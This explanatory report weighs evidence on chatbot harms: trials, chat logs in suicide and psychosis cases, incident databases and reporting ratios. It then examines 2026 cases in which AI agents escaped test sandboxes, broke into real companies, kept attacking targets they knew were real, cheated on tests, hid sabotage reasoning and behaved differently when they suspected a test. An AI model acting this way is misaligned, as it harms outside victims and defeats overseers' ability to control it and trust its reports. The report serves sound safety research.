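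Other trials had different results. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion daily or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), loneliness fell faster among people given Flourish, an app intended to improve well-being, than in the control group. These results do not necessarily contradict those of Zhao and colleagues, because the trials tested different products against different alternatives.

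### What to compare chatbots with

Studies of smoking could compare smokers with people who did not smoke. The right comparison for chatbot users is less obvious, because someone without a chatbot might ask a friend, use a search engine or do nothing, and someone without the latest model might use an older one. The choice of comparison can change the result completely. Suppose a new model's users have 150 crises per 100,000 people a year, and similar people have the following rates with the alternatives.

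| Comparison | Crises per 100,000 people | Relative risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 100 | 1.5 |
| Search engine | 120 | 1.25 |
| Earlier model | 200 | 0.75 |

With these invented figures, the new model is harmful compared with no chatbot but much safer than the model it replaced.

Comparing people who use a chatbot with people who don't is the right test of general causation. It also shows what a ban might achieve, although that depends on what people would do instead. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, 7.7% of the written answers from the 14-day group mentioned turning to other people for help or company that participants would otherwise have sought from AI. If the claim is that conversation itself is dangerous, a search engine is a better comparison because it can supply much of the same information without sympathy or encouragement.

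If the complaint is about a particular behavior, such as agreeing with delusions, the best comparison is a version of the same model that does it less. *Optimising for Flourishing* mentions a three-week trial that assigned people to more or less sycophantic (flattering and agreeable) chatbots. The English court in *XYZ v. Schering* similarly compared newer contraceptive pills with older ones. This comparison is most useful to a regulator who wants to change a behavior without banning the product. But a developer should not be free to choose any earlier model as the baseline, since a sufficiently dangerous one would make every later model look safe.

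### Chat logs and the death suits

Families have brought wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and Character.AI, which require proof about one person. In November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven suits alleging that ChatGPT was emotionally manipulative and acted as a "suicide coach," according to a press release cited in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026). In August 2026 Diel and colleagues wrote that no court had yet decided whether the allegations in lawsuits over chatbots were true.

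Chat logs provide evidence in these cases that most toxic tort plaintiffs lack. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025 after sending ChatGPT more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. The chatbot allegedly gave him instructions and offered to help with a suicide note. A medical history might record earlier depression or medication, while a log can show when he first mentioned suicide, whether he or the chatbot raised a subject, how the replies changed over several months, and whether the chatbot directed him to people who could help.

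Chat logs are especially useful for establishing the order of events. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a hospital with delusions and hallucinations. Her parents had found thousands of messages between her and a chatbot, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. The messages began three months earlier, and her use was heavy well before the crisis. But she also had a slight fever and had had cold symptoms, confusion and total insomnia for a week, so her doctors had to investigate physical causes that a log could not reveal.

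The order of events is less helpful when several possible causes appear together. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother. In her log, a chatbot encouraged the belief and assured her that she was not crazy, but she had also gone without sleep and was taking prescription stimulants. Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin add in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (2026) that her symptoms returned when she kept using AI after coming off her medication. Her AI use may have caused the relapse, but so may stopping the medication.

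A log also cannot reliably show a person's state of mind. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* points out that two users may write similar messages in very different mental states, and that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least. A log also can't show what would have happened without the chatbot, just as Ann can't tell whether her headache would have gone away without aspirin. Even a shocking reply may have made no difference to someone who had already decided to act. A chatbot may also have hastened a death without any single reply that looks dangerous, for example by keeping the person awake or away from friends.

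Abesadze and colleagues include a study of 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations with people who had experienced delusional spirals. The study can show what those conversations had in common, such as constant agreement, but not how often similar conversations end harmlessly. Researchers can't learn that by reading more logs from people who were harmed. They also need logs from users who stayed well.

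Evidence that a chatbot caused harm is stronger when doctors can check one of the steps that led to the harm. Abesadze and colleagues describe a 60-year-old man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide because of chatbot misinformation and developed paranoia and hallucinations. A diagnosis of bromide poisoning identifies the cause of the symptoms, so the main remaining question was where he got the idea to take bromide, which a chat log could answer. In another case, a chatbot supported a 19-year-old's fear that his antipsychotic medication was poisonous. His psychosis did not respond to the tablets because he was not taking them as prescribed, and he improved after doctors switched him to a long-acting injection. They also educated him about his illness and helped restore his social support, so the injection may not fully explain his improvement.

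In most cases the chatbot is likely to be one cause among several. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose doctors did not consider the chatbot the main cause of his illness, but thought it had affected his behavior and treatment. A lawsuit could still succeed in such a case, since being a substantial factor in the harm was enough in Kaley's case against Meta and YouTube.

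### A study that could settle general causation

The direct way to test whether chatbot use raises the risk of psychosis is to follow users and similar non-users, none of whom is ill at the start, and count how many in each group develop a first psychotic episode. Because psychosis is rare, such a study would have to be very large. A case-control study would need far fewer participants because it starts with people who have just fallen ill and compares their past chatbot use with that of similar healthy people.

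The following figures show how many people a study needs for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. They assume that 30 in 100,000 non-users develop psychosis each year. For the case-control study, they also assume that 30% of healthy people have had the exposure, which is within the range of survey estimates of how many people use chatbots for mental health.

| True relative risk | Follow-up study: people in each group, for one year | Case-control study: patients, with as many healthy people |
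|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78,000 | 140 |
| 1.5 | 262,000 | 420 |
| 1.2 | 1.4 million | 2,200 |

Studies of this size can show that the risk is higher, but not that it has more than doubled. If the true relative risk were 3, a follow-up study would need about 26,000 people in each group to detect an increase, but about 210,000 to show that the relative risk was above 2. A court that insists on firm proof of doubling therefore needs a much larger study than a regulator does. The case-control study would also have to be larger if the suspected exposure were rarer. If only 5% of healthy people used chatbots for several hours a day, the study would need about 510 patients to detect a doubled risk from such heavy use.

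The cheaper design, which compares the past chatbot use of people with and without psychosis, is easier to get wrong. Psychosis often begins with months or years of milder symptoms, which may lead people to use chatbots more. Researchers should therefore count only use from before the first symptoms, and should measure it from chat logs because people's memories may change after they fall ill. They would also need to account for earlier mental illness, loneliness, drug use and sleep. People who blame a chatbot may be more willing to share their logs than people who do not, so researchers would have to report how many in each group refused.

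*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* proposes a system in which patients donate their chatbot conversations and researchers link them, with consent, to hospital admissions and other health records. Researchers at UCSF and Stanford have begun using chat logs to study AI psychosis. One of them, the psychiatrist Sarma, says in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that whether chatbot use or psychosis comes first is a "chicken and egg" problem. The logs will be most informative about causation if the researchers can compare them with logs from similar people who did not become ill.

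The most convincing evidence would come from a randomized experiment. A developer about to introduce a protective feature could run one ethically by giving the feature to a random half of its users first. If enough users agreed to link their health records, researchers could see whether the feature reduced psychiatric emergencies. At a base rate of 30 emergencies per 100,000 people a year, they would need about 1.8 million people in each group to detect a reduction of one sixth. A hospital could not enroll that many people, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could if a small share of them consented.

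## Incident reports as evidence

Trials and large follow-up studies take years, so regulators often first hear of a new harm through reports of individual cases. A family sues, a doctor describes a patient, or a company admits that a test went wrong. These reports can give early warning, but counting them is a poor way to learn how often the harm occurs.

### What AI incident databases collect

Public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on the press. Anyone can submit a report to the nonprofit AI Incident Database, whose editors group articles about the same event. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that draws on news stories and labels each event an "incident" if it caused harm or a "hazard" if it plausibly could have.

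It isn't always clear what counts as one incident. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is a single entry about models that broke into three organizations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) counts three incidents across six test runs. A chart of AI incidents could show one, three or six for the same events. The OECD entry is also dated September 1, although the earliest break-in happened in April, so a monthly chart could show a rise in the wrong month.

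These databases also lack a denominator, which is the total number of users, conversations or tasks from which the incidents came. Suppose 700 million people use a chatbot, and 10 in 100,000 of them would die by suicide each year even without it. That is 70,000 deaths a year, and many of these people would have used the chatbot shortly before they died. A database could therefore contain many accurate reports of such deaths even if the chatbot had no effect. But if the chatbot raised the risk by 5%, it would cause 3,500 more deaths a year, and journalists might never report most of them.

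### Seventy-one articles about 36 cases

For *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) screened 214 news articles, mostly from Google News, and kept 71 that linked a specific person's psychiatric crisis to a chatbot. These described only 36 cases, so about half the articles repeated a case that another had covered.

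Most of the review's percentages are based on articles rather than cases, so a death covered by ten newspapers would count ten times. The abstract gives suicide as the outcome in 35 of 61 "cases," but the 61 are articles with a recorded outcome, and there were only 36 cases in all.

Journalists also choose which cases to cover. Among articles with a recorded outcome, 19 of the 21 about minors described a death, compared with 17 of the 35 about adults. Teenagers who recover rarely make the news, so this difference does not mean that teenagers in crisis are more likely to die. Lawsuits affect coverage too, since 42 of the 45 articles with information on legal action mentioned one. Drug regulators know this problem. *FDA Officials Explain When Litigation Can Impact Drug Safety Signals* (Brennan, 2019) describes a letter in which two officials wrote that reports connected with litigation can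 affect the search for side effects. When a law firm files seven suits against OpenAI in one month, coverage may increase without any change in the number of people harmed.

The articles often omitted information a court would need. Only 4 of the 71 explicitly mentioned another possible explanation for the crisis, and 38 did not say whether the person had a history of mental illness. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of 61 articles, and police or medical documents were the main evidence in one.

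In the articles Chung and colleagues reviewed, ChatGPT featured in 51 and Character.AI in 10. These counts can't show which chatbot is more dangerous because they don't account for how many people use each one. If ChatGPT had 40 times as many users, for example, Character.AI would have about eight times as many articles per user. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that they have no denominator and cannot estimate risk. They call for structured safety surveillance to find out whether the reported harms match a real clinical pattern.

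### How drug regulators find signals

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar problems with its reports of suspected side effects. People can report an event without proving that the drug caused it, many events go unreported, and publicity affects which ones people report. A patient and a drug company may also report the same event. The agency therefore warns against using these reports to calculate how often a side effect occurs.

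Regulators partly compensate for the missing denominator by comparing reports with other reports. One common measure, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), divides the share of one product's reports that mention a particular harm by the same share for all other products. The following example uses invented figures for chatbots.

| | Reports that mention psychosis | Other reports | All reports | Share that mention psychosis |
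|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chatbot | 12 | 188 | 200 | 6% |
| All other chatbots | 20 | 980 | 1,000 | 2% |

If *a* and *b* are the first two numbers in the top row, and *c* and *d* are those below them, the formula is:

PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c*/(*c* + *d*)] = 6% ÷ 2% = 3

A common screening rule flags a combination of product and harm for a closer look if the PRR is at least 2, the chi-squared statistic is at least 4, and there are at least 3 reports of the harm. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues give this rule and an alternative that uses a confidence interval in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*. The PRR threshold of 2 is unrelated to the doubling rule in court, which concerns the risk of falling ill.

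Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what we would expect if psychosis made up the same share of every chatbot's reports. Here that share would be 32 out of 1,200, so we would expect about 5 psychosis reports for the first chatbot instead of 12. *The role of antipsychotics and other drugs*, a study of a rare drug reaction, applies the same screening rule and gives this formula, in which *N* is the total number of reports:

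chi-squared = *N*(|*ad* − *bc*| − *N*/2)² ÷ [(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)]

The result is about 8.8, so the chatbot meets all three conditions. If it had only 50 reports and 3 of them mentioned psychosis, the PRR would still be 3, but chi-squared would be about 1.9. The chatbot would then fail the test, because chance could easily produce a difference that size with so few reports.

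A regulator that compares 20 chatbots on 50 kinds of harm makes 1,000 comparisons, and some will pass the test by chance. Cutroneo and colleagues therefore distinguish a high ratio from a signal, which is a pattern strong enough to justify investigation. Before calling a ratio a signal, reviewers check whether the side effect is already known. They also read the individual reports to see whether they contain enough detail, whether the patients' illnesses are similar, and whether considerations like Bradford Hill's suggest a causal link.

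FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* explains that the agency publishes a list of possible signals every quarter. A drug's appearance on the list means only that an evaluation is under way, and the FDA does not suggest that patients stop taking the drug in the meantime. After the evaluation, the agency may decide that no action is necessary, collect more data, change the drug's label, restrict how doctors use it or take it off the market.

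In July 2023, the FDA began investigating reports of suicidal thoughts and behavior among people taking GLP-1 drugs such as Wegovy, and it ultimately found no added risk. The first trials it reviewed showed no association but had too few cases to be conclusive. The agency then combined data from 91 trials, covering 107,910 patients, and found no increase in risk compared with a placebo. It also found no increase in the insurance records of about 2.2 million people with diabetes who had started either a GLP-1 drug or another type of diabetes drug. In January 2026, it asked the makers of three weight-loss drugs to remove a warning about suicidal thoughts, which had been on the labels since approval because of experience with older drugs (FDA, 2026).

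The reports were still useful because they prompted the agency to investigate. But it could answer the question in two and a half years only because the trials and insurance records already existed. No regulator has 91 placebo-controlled trials of chatbots, so a similar question about a chatbot could go unanswered for much longer.

### Why a ratio of 3 does not mean three times the risk

The PRR divides by the number of reports, whereas a relative risk divides by the number of people. The same 12 and 20 psychosis reports could come from groups of very different sizes.

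| Users of the first chatbot | Users of all the others | Psychosis reports per million users | Ratio of these rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 million | 12 and 2 | 6 |
| 5 million | 10 million | 2.4 and 2 | 1.2 |
| 10 million | 10 million | 1.2 and 2 | 0.6 |

The PRR is 3 in every row, but in the last row the first chatbot has fewer psychosis reports per user than the others. Even the per-user rates count only reports, and nobody knows how many cases went unreported.

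The PRR also depends on complaints that have nothing to do with psychosis. Suppose 100 of the first chatbot's 200 reports concern a billing error. Without that error, 12 of the remaining 100 reports would mention psychosis and the PRR would double to 6, although the product would be no more dangerous. Many minor complaints can therefore hide a serious problem. A chatbot that caused every kind of harm twice as often as its rivals could also have a PRR of 1 for each harm.

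Publicity or duplicate reports alone can produce a high PRR. If news coverage had prompted 8 of the 12 psychosis reports, without it 4 of 192 reports would mention psychosis, and the PRR would be about 1. If each case appeared twice, as cases did on average in the press review, the 12 reports would represent 6 cases. If the other reports contained no duplicates, removing the 6 duplicates would lower the PRR to about 1.5, below the screening threshold.

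Cutroneo and colleagues complain that many published studies ignore these limits and use reporting ratios to claim that a drug causes harm or to rank drugs by safety. They note that a few studies have found a weak correlation between reporting ratios and relative risks for confirmed side effects. That correlation supports using the ratio for screening, but not putting it into the formula for excess cases.

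### What AI databases would need

A database built from news stories cannot provide a sensible comparison group. In the press review, suicide was the outcome in 8 of 10 articles about Character.AI and 27 of 49 about ChatGPT, so the proportion was about 1.5 times as high for Character.AI. But all ten Character.AI articles concerned minors, and newspapers mostly cover minors in crisis when they die. The ratio therefore reflects press coverage at least as much as any difference between the chatbots.

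For the method to work, a database would need reports of ordinary complaints as well as disasters, because the ordinary complaints provide the baseline for detecting an excess. It would also need consistent categories. Drug regulators code side effects with a standard medical dictionary, so that reports are grouped together even when doctors describe the same illness differently. An AI database would need similar standard terms for psychological harm and for conduct such as unauthorized access to a computer.

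Each report should identify the model version and the date, since a company may change a chatbot's behavior without changing its name. It should also include the user's age, any earlier illness and other possible causes of the harm. A case number would let editors match reports from the family, the doctor and the company. Because much of this information is private, a regulator would probably have to collect it confidentially and publish only summaries.

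Someone would then have to follow up the signals. A chatbot company could supply the number of users by age and version, and the scheme for linking donated conversations to health records could provide cases for a proper study. Without this follow-up, people might worry about the signals for years and never learn whether the danger was real. Even so, the first stage would be fairly cheap, and regulators could use it to decide which harms to study first.

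### When the cause is not in doubt

For some harms, regulators can skip most of this. A signature disease has a single known cause, so there are no background cases to subtract and no need to calculate a relative risk. Asbestosis, for example, is a scarring of the lungs that by definition comes from asbestos.

Few diseases fit this definition perfectly. Schachtman Law objects to the standard example, the vaginal cancer linked to DES, because young women occasionally develop it without exposure to the drug. The objection is correct but makes little practical difference when the relative risk is very high. At a relative risk of 100, the excess fraction is 99%. Misdiagnosis is a more serious problem, even for a signature disease, because asbestosis, for example, can look like other kinds of lung scarring.

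The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 raise a similar problem of identification. An agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks using software tools. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype with some safeguards turned off, and the models escaped from a test environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet.

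Hugging Face detected and stopped the intruder. In a forensic analysis, the company reconstructed about 17,600 automated actions taken over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. Identifying whose models were responsible took longer. The break-in lasted from July 11 to 13, but OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity on its own network until July 19. It connected that activity to the break-in the next day, after Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. With logs from both companies, investigators could establish the cause without comparing break-in rates with and without AI.

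Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and found the three incidents. It had told its models they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that helped run the tests.

| Model | What it did | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Took login details from a company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | Continued the attack in all four runs |
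| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen login details to enter a security company's systems | Persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed anything. The first incident occurred in April, but Anthropic looked for it only after OpenAI's announcement. Incidents can therefore go unreported when nobody reads the logs, even if the logs are good.

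### Recurrence, severity and fault

Once the cause of an incident is known, a regulator still has to ask who was at fault, whether similar incidents are likely and how bad they could be.

OpenAI's own account contains strong evidence that the problem recurred. Its agents had gained unauthorized internet access by May 26. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm about a hacking test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. In early July the company took a compromised system offline, then resumed its hacking tests on July 7. The events that led to the Hugging Face break-in began the next day. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some of these early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that a day before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, it also described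 a separate case in which a model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

These episodes show that the problem has occurred more than once, but they do not show how often models behave this way. Anthropic's search found six such runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but that figure mixes different models and tasks. Tests designed to measure such conduct are a better source for the rate.

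Severity is harder to judge, because the damage depended partly on luck. At Hugging Face, the agents obtained administrator-level access to part of the company's systems and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI said its own customers' data was not affected. In Anthropic's second incident, the security company's scanner happened to install the malicious software during the hour or so that the software was online. Mythos 5 had no information that the company existed, and the same software could have run on a hospital's computer. A regulator should therefore consider what the access made possible as well as what the agents did with it.

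People can also disagree about fault after reading the logs. Gold and colleagues compare causes to the conditions that light a room, where the switch, the wiring and the bulb are all necessary. In Anthropic's case, the open internet connection, the misleading instructions, the lack of live monitoring and the model's own choices may all have been necessary for the harm. Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure," meaning that the main problem was the test setup, not the models' goals. That explains why the models initially attacked real systems, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognizing that its target was real. Anthropic itself says that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behavior.

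The operational explanation is weaker still for OpenAI, whose models broke through a barrier instead of using a connection left open by mistake. But OpenAI had also turned off safeguards and restarted its tests after earlier warnings. How a regulator divides the blame affects the remedy. Stricter rules for test environments would address the companies' mistakes, but a model that keeps attacking a target it has identified as real may also need different training. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* that the European Commission is assessing both companies' replies to its questions and may open formal investigations.

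Most of these facts come from the companies whose conduct is in question. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has urged independent investigations into the root causes of agents' misbehavior. Two of its staff and a scientist from the nonprofit Redwood Research, none of them paid by OpenAI, spent a total of six days at the company examining what the models did. According to Redwood Research, they focused mostly on July 7 to 13. The earlier incidents and OpenAI's own investigation were outside the scope of their review, although these bear most directly on whether the company should have acted sooner.

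## Test results as evidence of a model's propensity

A test of a model's propensity measures how often the behavior occurs under conditions set in advance, unlike a search of incident records.

### From scenarios to a rate

Testers write a set of scenarios, run the model through each one several times, and divide the number of runs that show the behavior by the total. They repeat the runs because a model's output is partly random, so it may refuse a request in one run and comply in the next.

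The security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of propensity tests in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes Gray Swan's test for cheating, which has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and repeats each variant of a scenario five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

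A low rate from a small test is imprecise. Twenty-five scenarios run five times each make 125 runs. One cheating run in 125 is a rate of 0.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02% to 4.4%. Gray Swan's total was probably not exactly 125, since 62.8% of 125 is not a whole number, but the interval would still be wide if the 0.8% represents only a few runs.

More repeats do not make up for having few scenarios. Suppose a model goes through 10 scenarios 100 times each, and always fails in one but never in the other nine. Its failure rate is 10%, and a formula that treats the 1,000 runs as independent gives an interval of about 8% to 12%. But the test has shown only one failure in 10 situations, which gives an interval of 0.3% to 45%. Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, collected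 30,000 replies from five models. Only six of their 30 questions were in the highest risk category, so the study gives very precise results for those six questions but much less precise results for dangerous questions in general.

In a study published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in March 2026, researchers gave three versions of ChatGPT 79 statements typical of psychosis and 79 neutral ones, according to Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026). Two clinicians rated how appropriate the 474 replies were. Testing each prompt once per version covers more situations than repeating fewer prompts, but it would probably miss a dangerous reply that ChatGPT gives to a particular prompt one time in 50.

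The definition of the behavior also affects the rate. Cantor and colleagues counted "direct" replies, which give specific information or guidance on the question asked. Such a reply may be dangerous if the question is about suicide methods, but it may be what a doctor would want if someone asks for advice about their own suicidal thoughts. Claude gave the most direct replies (78.1%), but that does not make it the most dangerous of the five, because the figure covers all 30 questions.

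Researchers often use another model to count how often a behavior occurs, and that model makes mistakes. Cantor and colleagues checked theirs against human raters on 300 replies, and the two agreed on 289. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, treats the cheating rates it measures as lower limits because its automated monitor may miss some cases. If a monitor catches 80% of cheating and has no false alarms, a measured rate of 8% means a true rate of 10%. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly warns that its figures show what its tool detected and are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model."

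A monitor that reads only a model's final answers may miss much of the sabotage that its private reasoning would reveal. AISI gave models a work history that included reasoning about sabotage, to see whether they would continue it. When Anthropic's Mythos Preview did continue, its private reasoning discussed the sabotage while it presented the work as harmless in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for two earlier Anthropic models, according to AISI.

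### What a perfect score allows

A model that never fails a test may still fail in use, and statisticians have a shortcut for how often, known as the rule of three. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

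| Clean runs | Highest compatible rate | Failures that rate would produce in a million similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |

The 3,000 in the second row is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. A regulator would be wrong to quote it as the expected harm, just as a developer would be wrong to quote the clean record as proof of safety. A tester would need roughly 70,000 clean runs to rule out a rate as low as the one in Anthropic's records, about one in 23,500. Running that many tests is feasible for a chatbot's replies but very expensive for an agent that works for hours on each task.

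The rule also applies only if the tasks in use resemble those in the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states in a change log that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings." Running the same scenarios 100,000 times would not show how the model behaves in settings the testers never thought of.

### Model tests and animal experiments

In toxic tort law, the closest thing to a model test is an animal experiment. Toxicologists can control and repeat the experiment, but a court then has to extrapolate from it to another species and usually to much smaller doses, as with the studies of infant mice in *Joiner*.

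Model testers can test the same model that the public uses, so they avoid the problem of species, but they still have a version of the problem of dose. Since failures in ordinary tasks are rare, testers often create situations in which a failure is unusually easy or tempting. Anthropic, for example, put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment). Mythos 5.2 used login details or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

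Multiplying 39% by the number of tasks Mythos 5 performs for customers would be a serious mistake, because few of those tasks offer such an opening. A better estimate needs another factor:

expected events = tasks × share of tasks with an opening × rate when there is an opening

If one task in 10,000 presented an opportunity like those in the test, a million tasks would produce about 39 events at Mythos 5's rate and 3 at Mythos 5.2's. The one-in-10,000 figure is invented, and outside testers cannot measure the real frequency. Developers could estimate it from their usage records.

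Without that factor, records of real events can mislead in the other direction. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts. The search found four break-ins, including one from January 2026 that the company's first search had missed, and no other cases as serious. That is a rate of less than one in 100 million, but most of the transcripts probably gave the model no chance to break into anything. All four break-ins happened during one outside partner's misconfigured tests.

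Interpreting a test also requires assumptions about how it relates to the behavior it stands in for. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) discuss proxy tasks, which are simpler tasks that testers use in place of a dangerous one. A model's failure at the proxy is reassuring only if the model must be able to do the proxy before it can do the dangerous task. This may not hold, because the model may find a route that its testers did not consider. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that if testers cannot justify such assumptions, nobody should draw conclusions beyond the specific test. They are writing about capability, but the same caution applies to propensity. For example, a model that does not tamper with one kind of file in a sandbox may still tamper with a customer's database.

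But that standard seems too strict for evidence of danger. If a model attacks strangers in a simulation, a regulator learns that it will do so under some conditions, even if nobody knows how common those conditions are. A test that finds no harmful behavior depends much more on assumptions, because it is reassuring only if it covered the situations that matter.

### Models that suspect a test

An AI model, unlike a laboratory mouse in a toxicology test, may be able to behave better because it knows it is being watched. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien uses the title term for a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, and notes that some models then appear less dangerous than they are. Testers usually look for evaluation awareness in the model's written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one AISI evaluation, a pre-release version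 of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) in 96% of cases.

Tests could greatly understate how often a model misbehaves if it suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test but misbehaves 60% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, the measured rate will be 4% × 60%, or 2.4%. In real use, if it never suspected a test, the rate would be 60%, which is 25 times as high.

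Testers could look only at the runs in which the model showed no suspicion. In a test of 1,000 runs, that would leave 40. Even if all 40 were clean, the true rate of the behavior could be as high as about 7%, by the rule of three, and those runs might differ from the rest in other ways. A model may also suspect a test without writing that down. Apollo Research (2026), an organization that tests AI models, argues that evaluation awareness undermines the evidence from tests, and expects more capable models to be better at hiding that awareness.

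More realistic tests would help, but they are hard to build. When AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, the agent worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity despite countermeasures, according to AISI's summary.

Suspicion that it is being tested can also make a model look worse. If its reasoning treats the people it is attacking as simulated, it may do things to them that it would not do to real people. A developer could use this to dismiss a bad result, but in the incidents of summer 2026, Mythos 5 persuaded itself that real targets were simulated and attacked them.

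### The app and the programming interface

Most people use a model through its developer's app. Other companies build products on the same model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model directly. The app may add filters, hidden instructions and crisis messages that the API lacks.

In March 2026, Cantor and colleagues put each of their 30 questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama 100 times through each route. Thirteen clinicians had already rated how risky it would be to answer each question directly.

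| Questions | Direct replies through the API | Direct replies in the app | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high risk | 24.8% | 4.6% | 5.4 |
| High risk | 80.1% | 48.4% | 1.7 |
| All 30 | 77.4% | 62.2% | 1.2 |

The difference is largest where a direct reply could do the most harm. A regulator who tested only the apps would therefore miss much of the risk to people who use the same models through other companies' products. Cantor and colleagues give the example of a child who mentions suicidal thoughts to an AI character in a video game, where the game's maker has added no crisis response.

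The API figures are probably a worst case, because the researchers sent the questions without added instructions. They expect products whose makers add instructions to fall between the two columns. The pattern also varied by company, and Gemini gave slightly more direct replies in its app than through its API. A test result is evidence about one model accessed in one way, so a rule based on tests needs to specify both the model and how it is accessed.

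### Replaying the July 2026 incident

In a July 2026 test, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and the model's usual safeguards against cyberattacks turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI (2026). AISI then tried to find out how often the same behavior would recur. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. That is 21%, with a confidence interval of about 11% to 35%.

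In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) began by replaying the worst run. During long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work so far and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, changed some of its facts, and let the model continue. A simulator without internet access responded to the model's actions.

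A tester can return a model to the same point many times and change one fact. To test whether Mythos 5 had attacked because it mistook the maintainer for part of the exercise, Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. After about four, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16.

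So a lack of information about the target does not explain the attack. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK," the model continued in only 3 of 25 samples. The explicit ban made a large difference, but 12% is still a high rate for ignoring one.

The replay covers one moment in one run. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out how widespread the behavior was, and ran eight models through them, again without the safeguards. Each exercise had a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model did not try, they classified the main reason found in its reasoning.

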